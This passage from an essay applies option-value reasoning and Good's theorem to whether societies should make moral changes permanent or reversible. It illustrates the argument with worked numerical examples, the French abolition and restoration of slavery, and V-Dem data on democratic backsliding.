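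Harm can also continue while the society waits. The simple threshold leaves this out because it treats G as constant. In the standard example, with r at 2% and w at 1%, one of the two events happens after about 33 years on average. If the change is right, the society loses 10 units for each of those years. Counting this loss reduces the value of waiting from 4,667 units to about 4,510, so the society should still wait. For a change lasting only 100 years, waiting is worth about 320 units and committing is worth 400, so the society should commit. The two choices are equally good for a change lasting about 230 years.

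When the existing practice may be a grave wrong, the required confidence can be quite low. Suppose that ending the practice permanently would add 100 units a year if right and subtract 10 if wrong. With the same rates, the threshold is odds of 0.3, or 23% confidence. A society with serious doubts about slavery would not need to be sure it was wrong before abolishing it permanently. But people who want to make their own values permanent can also claim that the existing practice is a grave wrong, so their estimate of how bad it is needs as much scrutiny as their estimate of the chance that they are right.

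Businesses sometimes invest early because a competitor might enter the market first, and Pindyck counts this among the cases where waiting can be impossible or costly. Political movements face a similar risk if a rival might make its own values permanent. In the standard example, with r at 2% and w at 1%, suppose a movement loses its chance to commit because a rival establishes a harmful value. Committing becomes better than waiting if the expected harm is more than 2,000 units.

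This reasoning is dangerous because each side can apply it to the other. Two movements that would both prefer to wait may each rush to commit because they fear the other will. An agreement to wait, or a temporary commitment that keeps the rival out, would protect them without making a possible mistake permanent.

### When inaction is irreversible

The bad news principle applies when acting is irreversible but waiting is not. *The Option Value of Life* (Burri, 2019) examines a case where the irreversible act is ending a life. A patient with a progressive, incurable disease has a 90% chance of a future full of suffering and a 10% chance of a largely symptom-free one. Burri scores the patient's life at 500 if it ends now, 400 with the painful future and 600 with the good one. The expected score for living on is 420, which is less than 500, so a simple comparison seems to favour an earlier death.

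Burri argues that this comparison is a mistake, because the patient can live on and find out how the disease develops, whereas death would permanently rule out the good future. Burri calls the result a "good news principle". If the patient could still choose an assisted death later, the severity of the bad outcome doesn't affect the choice between dying now and waiting. That choice still depends on how likely the good news is, how good it would be, and any suffering during the wait.

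Dixit and Pindyck had briefly suggested that people who are suicidal tend to assume that a bleak present will continue, and so overlook the value of remaining alive. They thought social taboos against suicide could help correct this error. Burri prefers to relieve people's suffering and help them see why their situation may be less hopeless than it seems.

Decisions about whether to preserve a tradition can have the same structure. If the last people who practise it die without passing it on, later generations may be unable to revive it, even if they come to value it. Continuing it for now preserves the choice. Whether to do so depends mainly on how valuable the tradition might turn out to be, compared with the resources needed to continue it and any harm it does.

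In other cases, both choices are irreversible. For example, governments cannot recover the cost of cutting emissions or the climate they lose by waiting. The OECD notes that they may also have to decide without knowing how likely catastrophic outcomes are, though they might learn this by waiting.

In the illustrative threshold, w can stand for the rate at which inaction becomes permanent. If a society learns the truth at a rate of 2% a year but its existing values become fixed at 10% a year, it needs odds of 1.2 to 1, or about 55% confidence, to commit to the change in the standard example. If w were 1%, it would need 75% confidence. The faster the existing values become permanent, the closer the threshold gets to the ordinary break-even confidence of 50%.

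## Whether later moral judgement will be better informed

Waiting is valuable in the standard example because the society will learn something by year 50. A forestry investor can count on learning next year's timber price, because buyers and sellers will set it publicly and everyone will agree on what it was. Moral questions have no comparable answer that everyone can be expected to accept. People fifty years from now will probably hold different moral opinions, but waiting for their judgement is useful only if they are better informed, which they may not be.

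### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational decision-maker's expected utility, and that it raises expected utility whenever it might change the decision. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A gambler can bet on black, winning 3 units if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong.

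| | Black urn | White urn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each urn | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the gambler has to choose without knowing the urn, she picks the row with the best average, which is 1. If she can find out first, she picks the best entry in each column, and these average 1.5. The average of the best entries can never be lower than the best average, and Fisher and Hanemann used this inequality to show that quasi-option value cannot be negative. The two are equal if the same action is best whatever she finds out. The inequality is about averages, so a gambler who finds out first can still end up with nothing, as she does when the urn is white.

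Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* spells out several assumptions that the proof makes. One is that learning does not change the situation. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match he has to keep dry to make sure that it is dry, which uses it up. The decision-maker must also be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. The prisoner would do better to refuse the evidence.

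Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will update properly can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information, and that there are good reasons to be unsure. A society that leaves a moral question to its descendants has more reason than most to be unsure, because it cannot control how they will reason.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the theorem can fail even for people who reason perfectly. One of his examples is a crime novel that is no fun once the reader knows who the villain is. Bradley and Steele would reply that this information isn't free, because it makes the novel worse.

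That reply doesn't work for another of Schwarz's cases. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the chooser to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. The chooser thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If he looks, he infers that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which is worth 50 cents by his original probabilities. Moral inquiry rarely works like this, so for value changes the assumption about proper updating matters more.

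### When free information does harm

Good's theorem also assumes that people can put a single probability on each claim, which is often unrealistic for moral claims. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that the theorem can fail when people can't do this. Bradley and Steele explain this with a second pair of urns, which hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are split between the urns is unknown. Before the gambler knows which urn the coin has selected, the chance of black is exactly 50% and the bet is worth 1. Once she knows, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If she ranks options by their lowest expected value, she will refuse to bet, whichever urn it is. Since she can foresee this, she would pay almost 1 unit not to find out which urn was selected.

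A moral debate could have the same effect. Suppose a society is 70% confident in the change in the standard example, but expects a debate to widen this to a range from 40% to 100%, whichever side argues better. Under the same rule, it would adopt the change today, for an expected 4,000 units. After the debate it would refuse, because the lowest expected value would be −2,000. So it would give up almost 4,000 units to prevent the debate.

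Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. They prefer the liberal rule that Greaves considers, which rejects an option only if some alternative does better on every probability in the range. They prove that this rule never requires paying to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so.

Information can also do harm when other people react to it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose a flood will ruin one of two farms, and neither farmer knows which. They can agree in advance to share the loss. But if a public forecast names the farm before they sign, the safe farmer has no reason to sign, and they lose an agreement both would have wanted without the forecast.

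Agreements about values can depend on ignorance in the same way. Two religious groups that don't know which of them will be the majority in a century might both accept a permanent guarantee of toleration. Once they know, the future majority may refuse. They have learned a fact about population rather than a moral truth. But a society that waits for moral knowledge will learn such facts too, and may therefore lose the chance to make a good commitment.

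*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* studies situations in which people's beliefs can trigger an irreversible collapse. For example, suppose depositors keep their money in a bank as long as they are at least 50% confident that it is sound, and a run would close it for good. They are now 60% confident, so they stay. A detailed report on the bank's finances would raise their confidence to 80% or lower it to 40%, with equal probability, so publishing it creates a 50% chance of a run. Good news would not make the bank safer, because depositors were already staying. In the paper's model, people who choose in advance how much the public will learn may therefore have to keep some of that information vague to avoid collapse.

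This effect depends on where beliefs start, though the paper presents it as general near the threshold. At 40% confidence, the depositors would run anyway, so a report that might reassure them could only help. Under the stated assumptions of the paper's main worked example, the chance that a false alarm ruins a solvent borrower falls to zero as information becomes more precise, but the paper mistakenly concludes that it rises to one. Still, a society that starts on the safe side of the threshold does face this danger. A truce between two groups may last only while nobody looks closely at past crimes, and an inquiry that would do good in a settled country could restart the war.

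### What moral information is worth

In the last chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* before its conclusion, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same reasoning to moral questions. They define moral information as anything, such as an argument, intuition or experience, that should change a person's degree of belief in at least one fundamental moral claim when they gain it. Its value is how much it is expected to improve the decision.

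In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity can provide one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. A campaign to get hens out of cages would instead improve the lives of 3,800 hens for every $100. She is 99% sure that improving hens' lives has no value. She gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's better life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, in which case the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years. The campaign's expected value is 1% of that, or 38,000 years, so she should fund the malaria charity.

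If she could first learn the moral truth for certain, she would have a 1% chance of switching to the hens and gaining 3.7 million healthy years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million through the malaria charity. If she had to pay for the information out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million. The three philosophers observe that, in practice, foundations and governments spend almost nothing on moral evidence.

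Because she cannot be certain, they also suppose that she reads the philosophical literature and that the balance of arguments there favours the correct view only some of the time.

| How often the literature is right | What consulting it is worth |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | about $300,000 |
| 70% | nothing |

At 70%, she would fund the malaria charity whichever side the literature favoured. The cut-off is about 73%, and just above it the literature is worth very little. Her starting view leans so heavily against hens that most findings in their favour would be false positives, even if philosophers were fairly reliable.

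Their other example is a student choosing between a legal career, which would help her family, and charity work, which would save lives abroad. By their figures, she should be willing to give up about sixteen of her forty working years to learn for certain how to weigh the two. They don't recommend this, since a few years of study might teach her most of what she needs. Both results depend on invented degrees of belief and show only that moral information can be very valuable.

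The reliability figure is the hardest to estimate. The chapter opens with an ice-cream seller who pays for a weather forecast and can check the forecaster's record against the weather. Nobody can check moral philosophy's record this way, because anyone who judges its past answers has to rely on their own moral opinions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest looking instead at how often and how much previous study has changed one's mind.

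Christian Tarsney objected that such changes might reflect overconfidence rather than learning. The three authors accept that people often make too much of a new moral argument, but point out that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They add that someone who studies moral philosophy meets more arguments than someone who doesn't. That makes learning more likely, but counting how many people changed their minds still can't show whether they changed them in the right direction.

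### Refining values before acting

A society may also be unsure what its own values amount to in a particular case. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this kind of doubt. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild. At first each sees only two options, dividing the fruit or fighting over it, and any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they think about what they want it for, and find that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastries. Dividing the orange turns out to cover several options, one of which gives each person everything they care about.

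In the model, refining an act means splitting it into two more specific acts that the agent had not previously told apart. Beforehand, she does not know what distinction she will find or how she will value the two versions. Call their values u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability of the first version, given that the original act A takes place. The theorem requires two conditions:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

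P(u₁ ≠ u₂) > 0

The first condition, the refinement reflection principle, requires the agent's present valuation of the act, U₀(A), to equal the value she expects to give it after refining it. If she expects to value it more highly on reflection, she should already value it more highly. The second condition, refinement uncertainty, requires her to think it possible that the two versions differ in value.

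The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. After refining her best act, the agent can choose the better version instead of accepting the mixture. Her expected utility is therefore at least E[max(u₁, u₂)], which is greater than U₀(A).

For instance, suppose a reform has two versions, and a society expects each to be worth 4 units a year. It thinks there is an even chance that closer study will show that one version is worth 10 and the other −2, with each equally likely to be the better one. Otherwise, both are worth 4. A society that chooses without studying the reform can expect 4 units a year. One that studies it first can choose the version worth 10 if there is one, so it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 units a year.

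The main theorem assumes that the pause costs nothing. London and Mohseni also cover the case in which every round of refinement has the same fixed cost and each is expected to bring a smaller gain than the one before. The agent should then continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If successive rounds would bring gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 units and each costs 1, the agent should stop after two. London and Mohseni leave unpredictable costs to later work, so the result gives no direct guidance to a society that might lose its chance to act during the pause, or whose existing practices do growing harm in the meantime.

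They find that refinement also helps in some conflicts where ordinary information can do harm. Opponents may discover a version of an act that both prefer, as the arborist and the baker did. Their result for two-player conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss applies only to the best equilibrium for the two players together. It also assumes that both players hold the same beliefs about what refinement might reveal, so real opponents may gain less.

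A long pause raises a further problem, because the theorem is about one agent who refines her own values and then makes her own choice. A society that waits 50 years hands both tasks to other people. They may draw different distinctions, and they will choose the version that is best by their values at the time.

### Knowing better and wanting something else

The two conditions do not by themselves separate reflection from drift. Suppose that both versions of the reform are worth 4 units a year by the society's present values, and that closer study would never change this. Over 50 years, fashion will lead people to value one version at 10 and the other at −2, with chance deciding which. The expected average is still 4 and the two values differ, so both conditions hold and the theorem gives a gain of 6 units a year. By its present values, the society has gained nothing. London and Mohseni exclude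 such cases by interpretation. They mean to model "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", not changes in the commitments themselves.

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli similarly distinguish preferences that change because people learn something about the world from those that change fundamentally. A child who wanted to be a firefighter may later prefer to be a tax accountant, perhaps because she found out about the night shifts or perhaps because she simply wants a different kind of life. Economists have often assumed that only information changes, but Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change too.

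In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled a person who is uncertain about her own preferences, represented by a utility function, and updates her beliefs about them as she gains experience. *Adaptive Utility* (1987) is a reprint of this work. A companion chapter, *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), treats early exploration as worthwhile for the information it provides. Adaptive utility had received little attention by the time Houlding developed it further in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008).

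Suppose someone has never eaten an oyster. In a model like Cyert and DeGroot's, how much she would enjoy one is already fixed, and trying one gives her evidence about it, so her later choices will be better by her current standards. But if she acquires the taste by eating oysters every week, how much she enjoys them has changed, and her later enjoyment is no evidence of how much she would have liked them on the first day. An observer would see her order oysters in the same way in both cases.

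Skyrms offers a way to tell the two apart from the inside. He shows that Good's theorem holds even when the only new input is further thought, as long as the person regards the coming change of mind as learning. For any claim m, this means that

P(m | later probability of m is r) = r

Suppose a society is 70% confident in a value change and then hears from a trustworthy source that its descendants will be 90% confident. The society regards its descendants as better informed if it would raise its own confidence to 90%, and as merely having a different opinion if it would stay at 70%.

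So a society that foresees a shift of opinion and regards it as learning cannot consistently keep its present view. If it expects its descendants to be 90% confident on average because one party will control the schools, it must either become 90% confident today or admit that it does not trust the process. This test detects only predictable drift. If chance decides which way opinion moves, as with the two versions of the reform, later opinion can be worthless as evidence even if the average stays the same.

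Suppose the society in the standard example lets its descendants decide at year 50, and they are able and willing to act on their opinion. Either they have learned the truth, or their opinion results from drift and is equally likely to favour or oppose the change, whatever the truth is.

| Chance that the later opinion is drift | Value of leaving the decision to descendants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6,650 |
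| 25% | about 5,460 |
| 50% | 4,275 |
| 75% | about 3,090 |
| 100% | 1,900 |

Adopting the change permanently today is worth 4,000 units, so waiting is better as long as the chance of drift is below about 56%. In the last row, waiting is worth only half the 3,800 units the society would get by postponing the change and then adopting it regardless. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it applies to a decision-maker who can ignore worthless information, and descendants whose values have drifted will not ignore their own opinions.

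How people reached a moral view can help show whether it is better informed. Later critics of the sterilisation laws knew more genetics than Galton did, and could hear from people whom the state had sterilised. Agreement is poor evidence that a norm is right when a regime has banned the norm's opponents, even if nearly everyone accepts the norm after two generations. It is stronger evidence when societies with different rulers and religions reach the same view independently.

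Moral realists would take a later reversal as possible evidence about a moral fact that has not changed. On their view, if people in 2075 reject a norm that people hold today, at least one generation is mistaken, and the question is which was in a better position to know. Coming later helps if people have gained new arguments and experience, but not if they grew up hearing only one side.

For anti-realists who judge moral views by what people would accept after full reflection, the reversal shows that today's people were mistaken only if they too would have reached the new view by reflecting from their own starting values. If their descendants started from different values, each generation may be right by its own standard. Even for one person there may be no single answer, since the order in which she meets the arguments could affect her conclusion.

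An anti-realist who is still undecided may therefore have as much reason to wait as a realist. One with firm convictions has less to learn from people who don't share them, and may even see value drift as a reason to make her values permanent while she can. She might still keep a change reversible because she thinks later generations should live by their own values. Quasi-option value does not include this reason, which would hold even if nobody ever learned anything.

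## How often openness undoes good changes

If later generations may reason worse than present ones, or want something else, then leaving a change open to reversal creates the risk that they will undo a good change, which is a mistaken reversal. The correctable version of the standard example mostly left this risk out by assuming that society would reverse only mistakes.

### Balancing the two risks

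The formula below is an illustration and does not come from the literature. As before, p is the probability that the change is right, and G and L are the total gain and loss, here for a change that stays in force throughout. Time in force is the share of the period during which the changed value prevails. Call it q1 if the change is right and q0 if it is wrong. A permanent change has a time in force of 100% either way, so it is worth pG − (1 − p)L. A change that society can undo is worth

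p × q1 × G − (1 − p) × q0 × L

Subtracting one from the other shows that openness beats permanence when

(1 − p) × L × (1 − q0) > p × G × (1 − q1)

The left side is the loss society can expect to avoid by undoing a mistake, and the right side is the gain it can expect to give up by undoing a good change.

In the standard example, a mistake that ends after 50 years is in force for 5% of the 1,000 years. Openness then avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 10,000 × 0.95 = 2,850 units but gives up 7,000 × (1 − q1), where q1 is the share of the time that a good change is in force. The two are equal when q1 is about 59%, so openness is still better even if mistaken reversals leave society without a good change for 400 of the 1,000 years.

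But that tolerance depends on mistakes ending quickly. Suppose a good change would be in force 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. The open version is worth 4,200 − 1,200 = 3,000 units, compared with 4,000 for the permanent one. Good changes are in force more of the time than bad ones, but not by enough to make up for the value lost when good changes are undone.

### Reversal that ignores merit

If people undo good and bad changes equally readily, q1 and q0 are the same number, q, and the open change is worth

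q × [pG − (1 − p)L]

This is the value of the permanent change, scaled down, so with q at 50% the standard example is worth 2,000 units instead of 4,000. If good and bad changes are equally likely to be reversed, the possibility of reversal never adds value to a change with positive expected value, and usually reduces it. Being able to undo a change is worth having only if people tend to use that ability on mistakes, which is the covariance argument in another form. If the change has negative expected value, this kind of reversal reduces the expected damage, but refusing the change would avoid all of it.

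The condition can be rearranged to show how selective people need to be:

(1 − q0) / (1 − q1) > [p / (1 − p)] × (G / L)

The left side is the ratio of the time a bad change spends out of force to the time a good one does. In the standard example, this ratio has to be more than 2.33, the odds that the change is right. If a good change is in force 60% of the time and a bad one 40%, the ratio is only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

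| Confidence that the change is right | How many times longer a mistake must be out of force | q1 needed if q0 is 5% | q1 needed if q0 is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 59% | 74% |
| 90% | 9 | 89% | 93% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 99.4% |

The case for permanence therefore grows stronger as confidence that the change is right (p) rises. Someone who thinks a change is as likely to be wrong as right should prefer openness if people are even slightly more likely to undo a bad change than a good one. At 99% confidence, even rare and brief mistaken reversals do more expected harm than openness prevents.

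Larger losses, by contrast, favor the open version. If a bad change does 30 units of harm a year, the permanent version is worth −2,000 units. The open version, in which good changes are in force 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, is still worth 4,200 − 3,600 = 600 units. A moderately selective society can therefore have reason to try a change that it ought not to make permanent.

How a change ends affects how selective its reversal is likely to be. Fading can be selective if supporters maintain the good changes and abandon the ones they come to regret. But supporters also die, run out of money and lose interest, and when a norm fades for those reasons, its fading is not evidence of whether it was right.

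### Reviewing a change more than once

Suppose people review the change in the standard example every 50 years and keep it, repeal it or bring it back. Each review is independent and has an 80% chance of reaching the correct verdict, whether the change is good or bad. A good change is then in force 81% of the time and a bad one 24%, so the open version is worth 5,670 − 720 = 4,950 units, more than the permanent version.

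If the reviews are correct only 70% of the time, the open version is worth 4,000, the same as permanence. When gains and losses are equally large, openness is worth more than permanence only if reviewers are right more often than the people now deciding expect to be. A society that is 70% confident can therefore benefit from fairly ordinary reviewers, while one that is 99% confident would need reviewers who are almost never wrong.

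It also matters whether a repeal can itself be reviewed. If it can't, reviewers can repeal the change, but nobody can ever bring it back.

| Rule for review | Good change in force | Bad change in force | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review: the change is permanent | 100% | 100% | 4,000 |
| Every 50 years, and repeal can be undone | 81% | 24% | 4,950 |
| Every 50 years, and repeal is final | 25% | 6% | about 1,540 |

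The reviewers are 80% reliable in both of the last two rows. But when repeal is final, a good change has to pass every review, and its chance of passing the first five is only about one in three. Openness protects good changes only if people can restore one they undid by mistake, and the harm openness does depends on how long they take to restore it.

### The French abolition of slavery

France abolished slavery in its colonies, wrongly restored it, and abolished it again 46 years later. In 1789, the colonies held about 800,000 enslaved people, more than 450,000 of them in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, according to the Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage's *1802, le rétablissement de l'esclavage* (2021), a guide for French teachers. In August 1791, the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue revolted. Two years later, the Republic's commissioners on the island proclaimed abolition. The historian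 Gauvin, in *The abolition of slavery and the case of Reunion Island*, explains that they had no permission from Paris but needed Black soldiers to fight the British and Spanish armies. On 4 February 1794, the National Convention, the revolutionary parliament, extended abolition to every French colony, with no delay and no compensation for slave owners.

The decree took effect only in Saint-Domingue, Guadeloupe and French Guiana. Colonists in Martinique handed their island to the British, who kept slavery. In 1796, colonists on Isle de France, now Mauritius, seized the two commissioners from Paris and put them on a ship to the Philippines. The first abolition never took effect on nearby Réunion either.

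The constitution of 1795 made the colonies part of the Republic and subject to the same constitutional law as mainland France. The Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage considers that this made a return to slavery constitutionally impossible. Four years later, after Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in November 1799, a new constitution removed that obstacle by placing the colonies under "special laws".

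Bonaparte had no fixed view on slavery. In August 1800 he told his Council of State that the English would already have Saint-Domingue if its Black inhabitants' interest in staying free had not attached them to France. In November 1801 he assured the islanders that the Republic would never let anyone take their freedom, while he prepared to send more than 30,000 soldiers to the island. By May 1802 he was telling the Council, "I am for the whites, because I am white."

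The law of 20 May 1802 kept slavery in the colonies where the first abolition had never taken effect. The Tribunate, one of the legislative chambers, had approved it by 54 votes to 27. Bonaparte then restored slavery in Guadeloupe in July and in Guiana in December. Neither decree used the word "slavery", according to Éduscol's *Le rétablissement de l'esclavage* (2021), published by the French education ministry. The Guadeloupe decree merely put the island back under the laws of 1789. French troops crushed the resistance in Guadeloupe but lost in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804.

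The Second Republic abolished slavery again on 27 April 1848. Nearly 250,000 people became French citizens, according to the French national library's *The abolition of slavery. 1848*. Gauvin attributes the decision to fear of slave revolts in Martinique and Guadeloupe rather than to humanitarian feeling. Revolts in both colonies forced abolition there in May, before the Republic's officials arrived.

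In Guadeloupe and Guiana, abolition was in force for 8 years after 1794 and has been in force for the 178 years since 1848, or about 80% of the time from 1794 to 2026. That is well above the 59% threshold for openness in the standard example. But the same calculation in 1848 would have given 8 years out of 54, or 15%. The percentage also counts all years equally, even though someone born into slavery in 1803 who died before 1848 lived only in years without abolition.

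The French case also shows how hard it can be to recognise a mistaken reversal at the time. According to Éduscol, the prevailing view in 1802 was that the abolition of 1794 had been a beautiful utopia, which the Convention had applied too fast, too early and against the nation's higher interests. Supporters of slavery could also cite new books of "scientific racism", including one from 1801 that ranked five human races. They could therefore present the restoration of slavery as a lesson learned from experience. Slave owners and shipping merchants, who had never accepted abolition, had more obvious motives, and Bonaparte's minister for the colonies, Denis Decrès, firmly opposed abolition.

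A permanent abolition in 1794 would have spared Guadeloupe and Guiana 46 years of slavery. But if Bonaparte had been able to make his 1802 restoration of slavery permanent, abolition would have been in force there for only 8 of the 232 years since 1794. Because his decision could also be reversed, the Second Republic was able to abolish slavery again in 1848.

### How often countries lose democratic gains

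Democracy provides a larger set of cases. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores how democratic countries are, using the judgements of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average country is about as democratic as in 1995, 10% below its 2012 peak. When countries are weighted by population, the world is back at its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. The weighted decline is larger because several very populous countries, such as India, have become less democratic.

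At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of them, or 54%. That number may still rise, since researchers identified the decline in eight of the 13 remaining democracies only in this report or the previous one. Recent democratic gains look especially fragile. In 20 of the 44 countries, the decline followed soon after a period of democratisation, a pattern the researchers call a "Bell-turn". Fourteen of those 20 were democracies at some point during this rise and decline, and only four still are.

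These rates cover only countries already in decline. The chance that a democracy declines at all is lower. In a policy brief, Nord and Lindberg (2025) report that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994. Where backsliding did begin, democracy broke down in 40 of the 49 episodes whose outcome is known. But 54% of the breakdowns since 1994 ended with democracy restored.

Together, these three rates imply that out of 100 democracies, 46 would start to decline, about 38 of those would break down, and about 20 of the 38 would recover, leaving 18 lost. This estimate is rough because it mixes countries with episodes of decline, and some countries decline more than once. Still, 18 in 100 is far lower than the 54% and 70% breakdown rates among countries already in trouble.

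But the recoveries may not last. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg listed the United States among countries that had stopped a decline before democracy broke down. A year later, Nord and colleagues ranked its ongoing decline as the fourth largest among those that did not follow a recent period of democratisation, and no longer classed it as a liberal democracy. Zambia, which the brief counts as a recovery, is also becoming less democratic again.

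Another count covers countries that tried to become democratic, including those that never fully succeeded. Between 1970 and 2024, 110 countries went through at least one period of democratisation. By 2024, 60 of them, or 55%, were democracies, according to Re: Russia's *Autocracy 2025* (2026), which summarises an article by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founder. The other 50 had gone back to autocracy or never consolidated their gains.

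The world has about as many autocracies (92) as democracies (87), but 28 of the countries now becoming less democratic began as democracies, while only ten of those now becoming more democratic began as autocracies. If democracy is better, countries are currently undoing the better system more often than the worse one. In 1992, by contrast, 73 countries were moving towards democracy. Selectivity can therefore change over time, and a society that chooses openness because its institutions correct mistakes well today may have much worse institutions in a century.

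Some governments that undo democratic gains also make them harder to restore. El Salvador's constitution banned immediate re-election, but after President Nayib Bukele's party used its control of Congress to replace Supreme Court judges, he won a second term in 2024. Congress abolished presidential term limits the following year. In Nicaragua, a new constitution in 2025 entrenched the rule of President Daniel Ortega and his party. These countries are moving towards the last row of the review table, where repeal is final and good changes fare worst.

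### Why the record does not supply q1 and q0

Neither kind of evidence measures time in force as the formula defines it. The French case is memorable because abolition was reversed, so it probably overstates how often good changes are undone. Britain abolished slavery in 1833 and never brought it back. Even for France, the time in force depends on the place, since abolition has lasted without a break in Haiti and did not reach Réunion until 1848.

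V-Dem's scores describe institutions, while a value change concerns norms or moral priorities. Institutions and values can change separately. A military coup may end a country's democracy while most of its people still want to vote, and that desire may then help them restore it. Elsewhere, people may lose interest in checks on government long before anyone removes those checks.

The fifty years of data on democracy are also too short a record, covering only a twentieth of the 1,000 years in the standard example. The share of those 1,000 years that a value spends in force depends on events far outside anyone's experience. An estimate of q1 from the early record will be too low if good changes tend to become more secure with age, and too high if they all face some small continuing risk of permanent loss.

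Evidence about q0 is weaker still. Prohibition in the United States lasted 14 years, and Swedish law allowed sterilisation without consent for 40 years. Over 1,000 years, these would be in force for 1.4% and 4% of the time, in line with the 5% in the standard example. But these are only mistakes that people have recognised and ended, and slavery persisted for thousands of years before abolition. The 5% figure is therefore probably too favourable to openness, though by an unknown amount.

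Any such measurement also depends on a prior judgement about which changes were good. If a change is still in dispute, its supporters would count a reversal as a loss and its opponents would count it as a correction.

### Protections that should perhaps be permanent

High confidence favours permanence, so there is a reasonable case for making some protections as permanent as possible. The best example is the ban on slavery. Suppose a society is 99% confident in the ban, and that if the ban were left open, q1 would be 80%, as in the French case, and q0 the usual 5%. With the gains and losses of the standard example, a permanent ban is worth 9,800 units and an open one about 7,915. Openness saves an expected 95 units by allowing a mistaken ban to be reversed, but loses an expected 1,980 by risking the reversal of a good one.

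Other features of the ban on slavery also support making it permanent. A mistaken reversal would do harm that restoring the ban later could not repair. The people it enslaved would also be in a poor position to end the mistake, because they would have no vote and their owners would profit from keeping it that way. In the French colonies, enslaved people had to rebel twice. The ban is also narrow, since it forbids one way of treating people and leaves later generations free to change their minds about nearly everything else, including how to organise work.

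The main objection is that people have often been just as sure of things that turned out to be wrong. Supporters of eugenics are one example. Bonaparte is another: he said that he was for the whites because he was white, that he had no other reason, and that this one was good. If people like these had used the formula, they would have entered a p close to 100% and concluded that their values should be permanent.

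The formula should use how often people who are that confident, on that sort of evidence, turn out to be right. Suppose that changes people are 99% sure of are right 90% of the time. If changes stay in force for the same lengths of time as before, a permanent change is worth 8,000 units and an open one 7,150, so a permanent change is still better. If such changes are right only 80% of the time, a permanent one is worth 6,000 and an open one 6,300. The two are equal at about 83%. The objection is decisive only if confident moral judgement is less reliable than this, and the historical record is too thin to show whether it is.

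The objection also applies much more to some changes than others. Support for sterilisation laws came largely from people the laws would never affect. People in very different societies have scrutinised the case against slavery for two centuries, and formerly enslaved people were among those who made it, which is a better reason for confidence in it than anyone's feeling of certainty.

A society that made protections permanent and left everything else open could still entrench slavery, though not a sterilisation law, which gives the state power over people instead of protecting them. Slave owners could invoke the right to property. Nicolas Lemarchand, a rich planter who represented Réunion in Paris in the 1790s, supported abolition but wanted compensation for the owners, and Gauvin notes that he relied on that right, as set out in the Declaration of the Rights of Man. Making it absolute and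 permanent in 1789, when the law still treated people as property, would have protected slavery.

Even people who are right about the principle can be wrong about the details. Victor Schoelcher, who led the campaign for the second abolition, proposed in 1833 to phase slavery out over 40 to 60 years. By 1840 he wanted to end it at once. If he had made his first plan permanent, slavery might have remained legal in French colonies until the 1870s or even the 1890s. The terms of the 1848 abolition were also flawed. The government compensated slave owners but rejected Schoelcher's proposal to give the people they had enslaved compensation and land. In Réunion, freed people had to sign a work contract or face forced labour as vagrants. A society that wanted to make abolition permanent in 1848 would have done well to entrench the ban on owning people and leave the rest of the settlement open to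 change.

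## Whether correction fails in the worst futures

The comparison between open and permanent changes has so far assumed that people are as likely to undo a terrible mistake as a small one. If the worst mistakes are the ones nobody corrects, openness is worth much less than the standard example suggests. Philosophers have discussed this possibility mainly in debates about human extinction, where the question is whether humanity should continue.

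### From keeping options alive to preventing extinction

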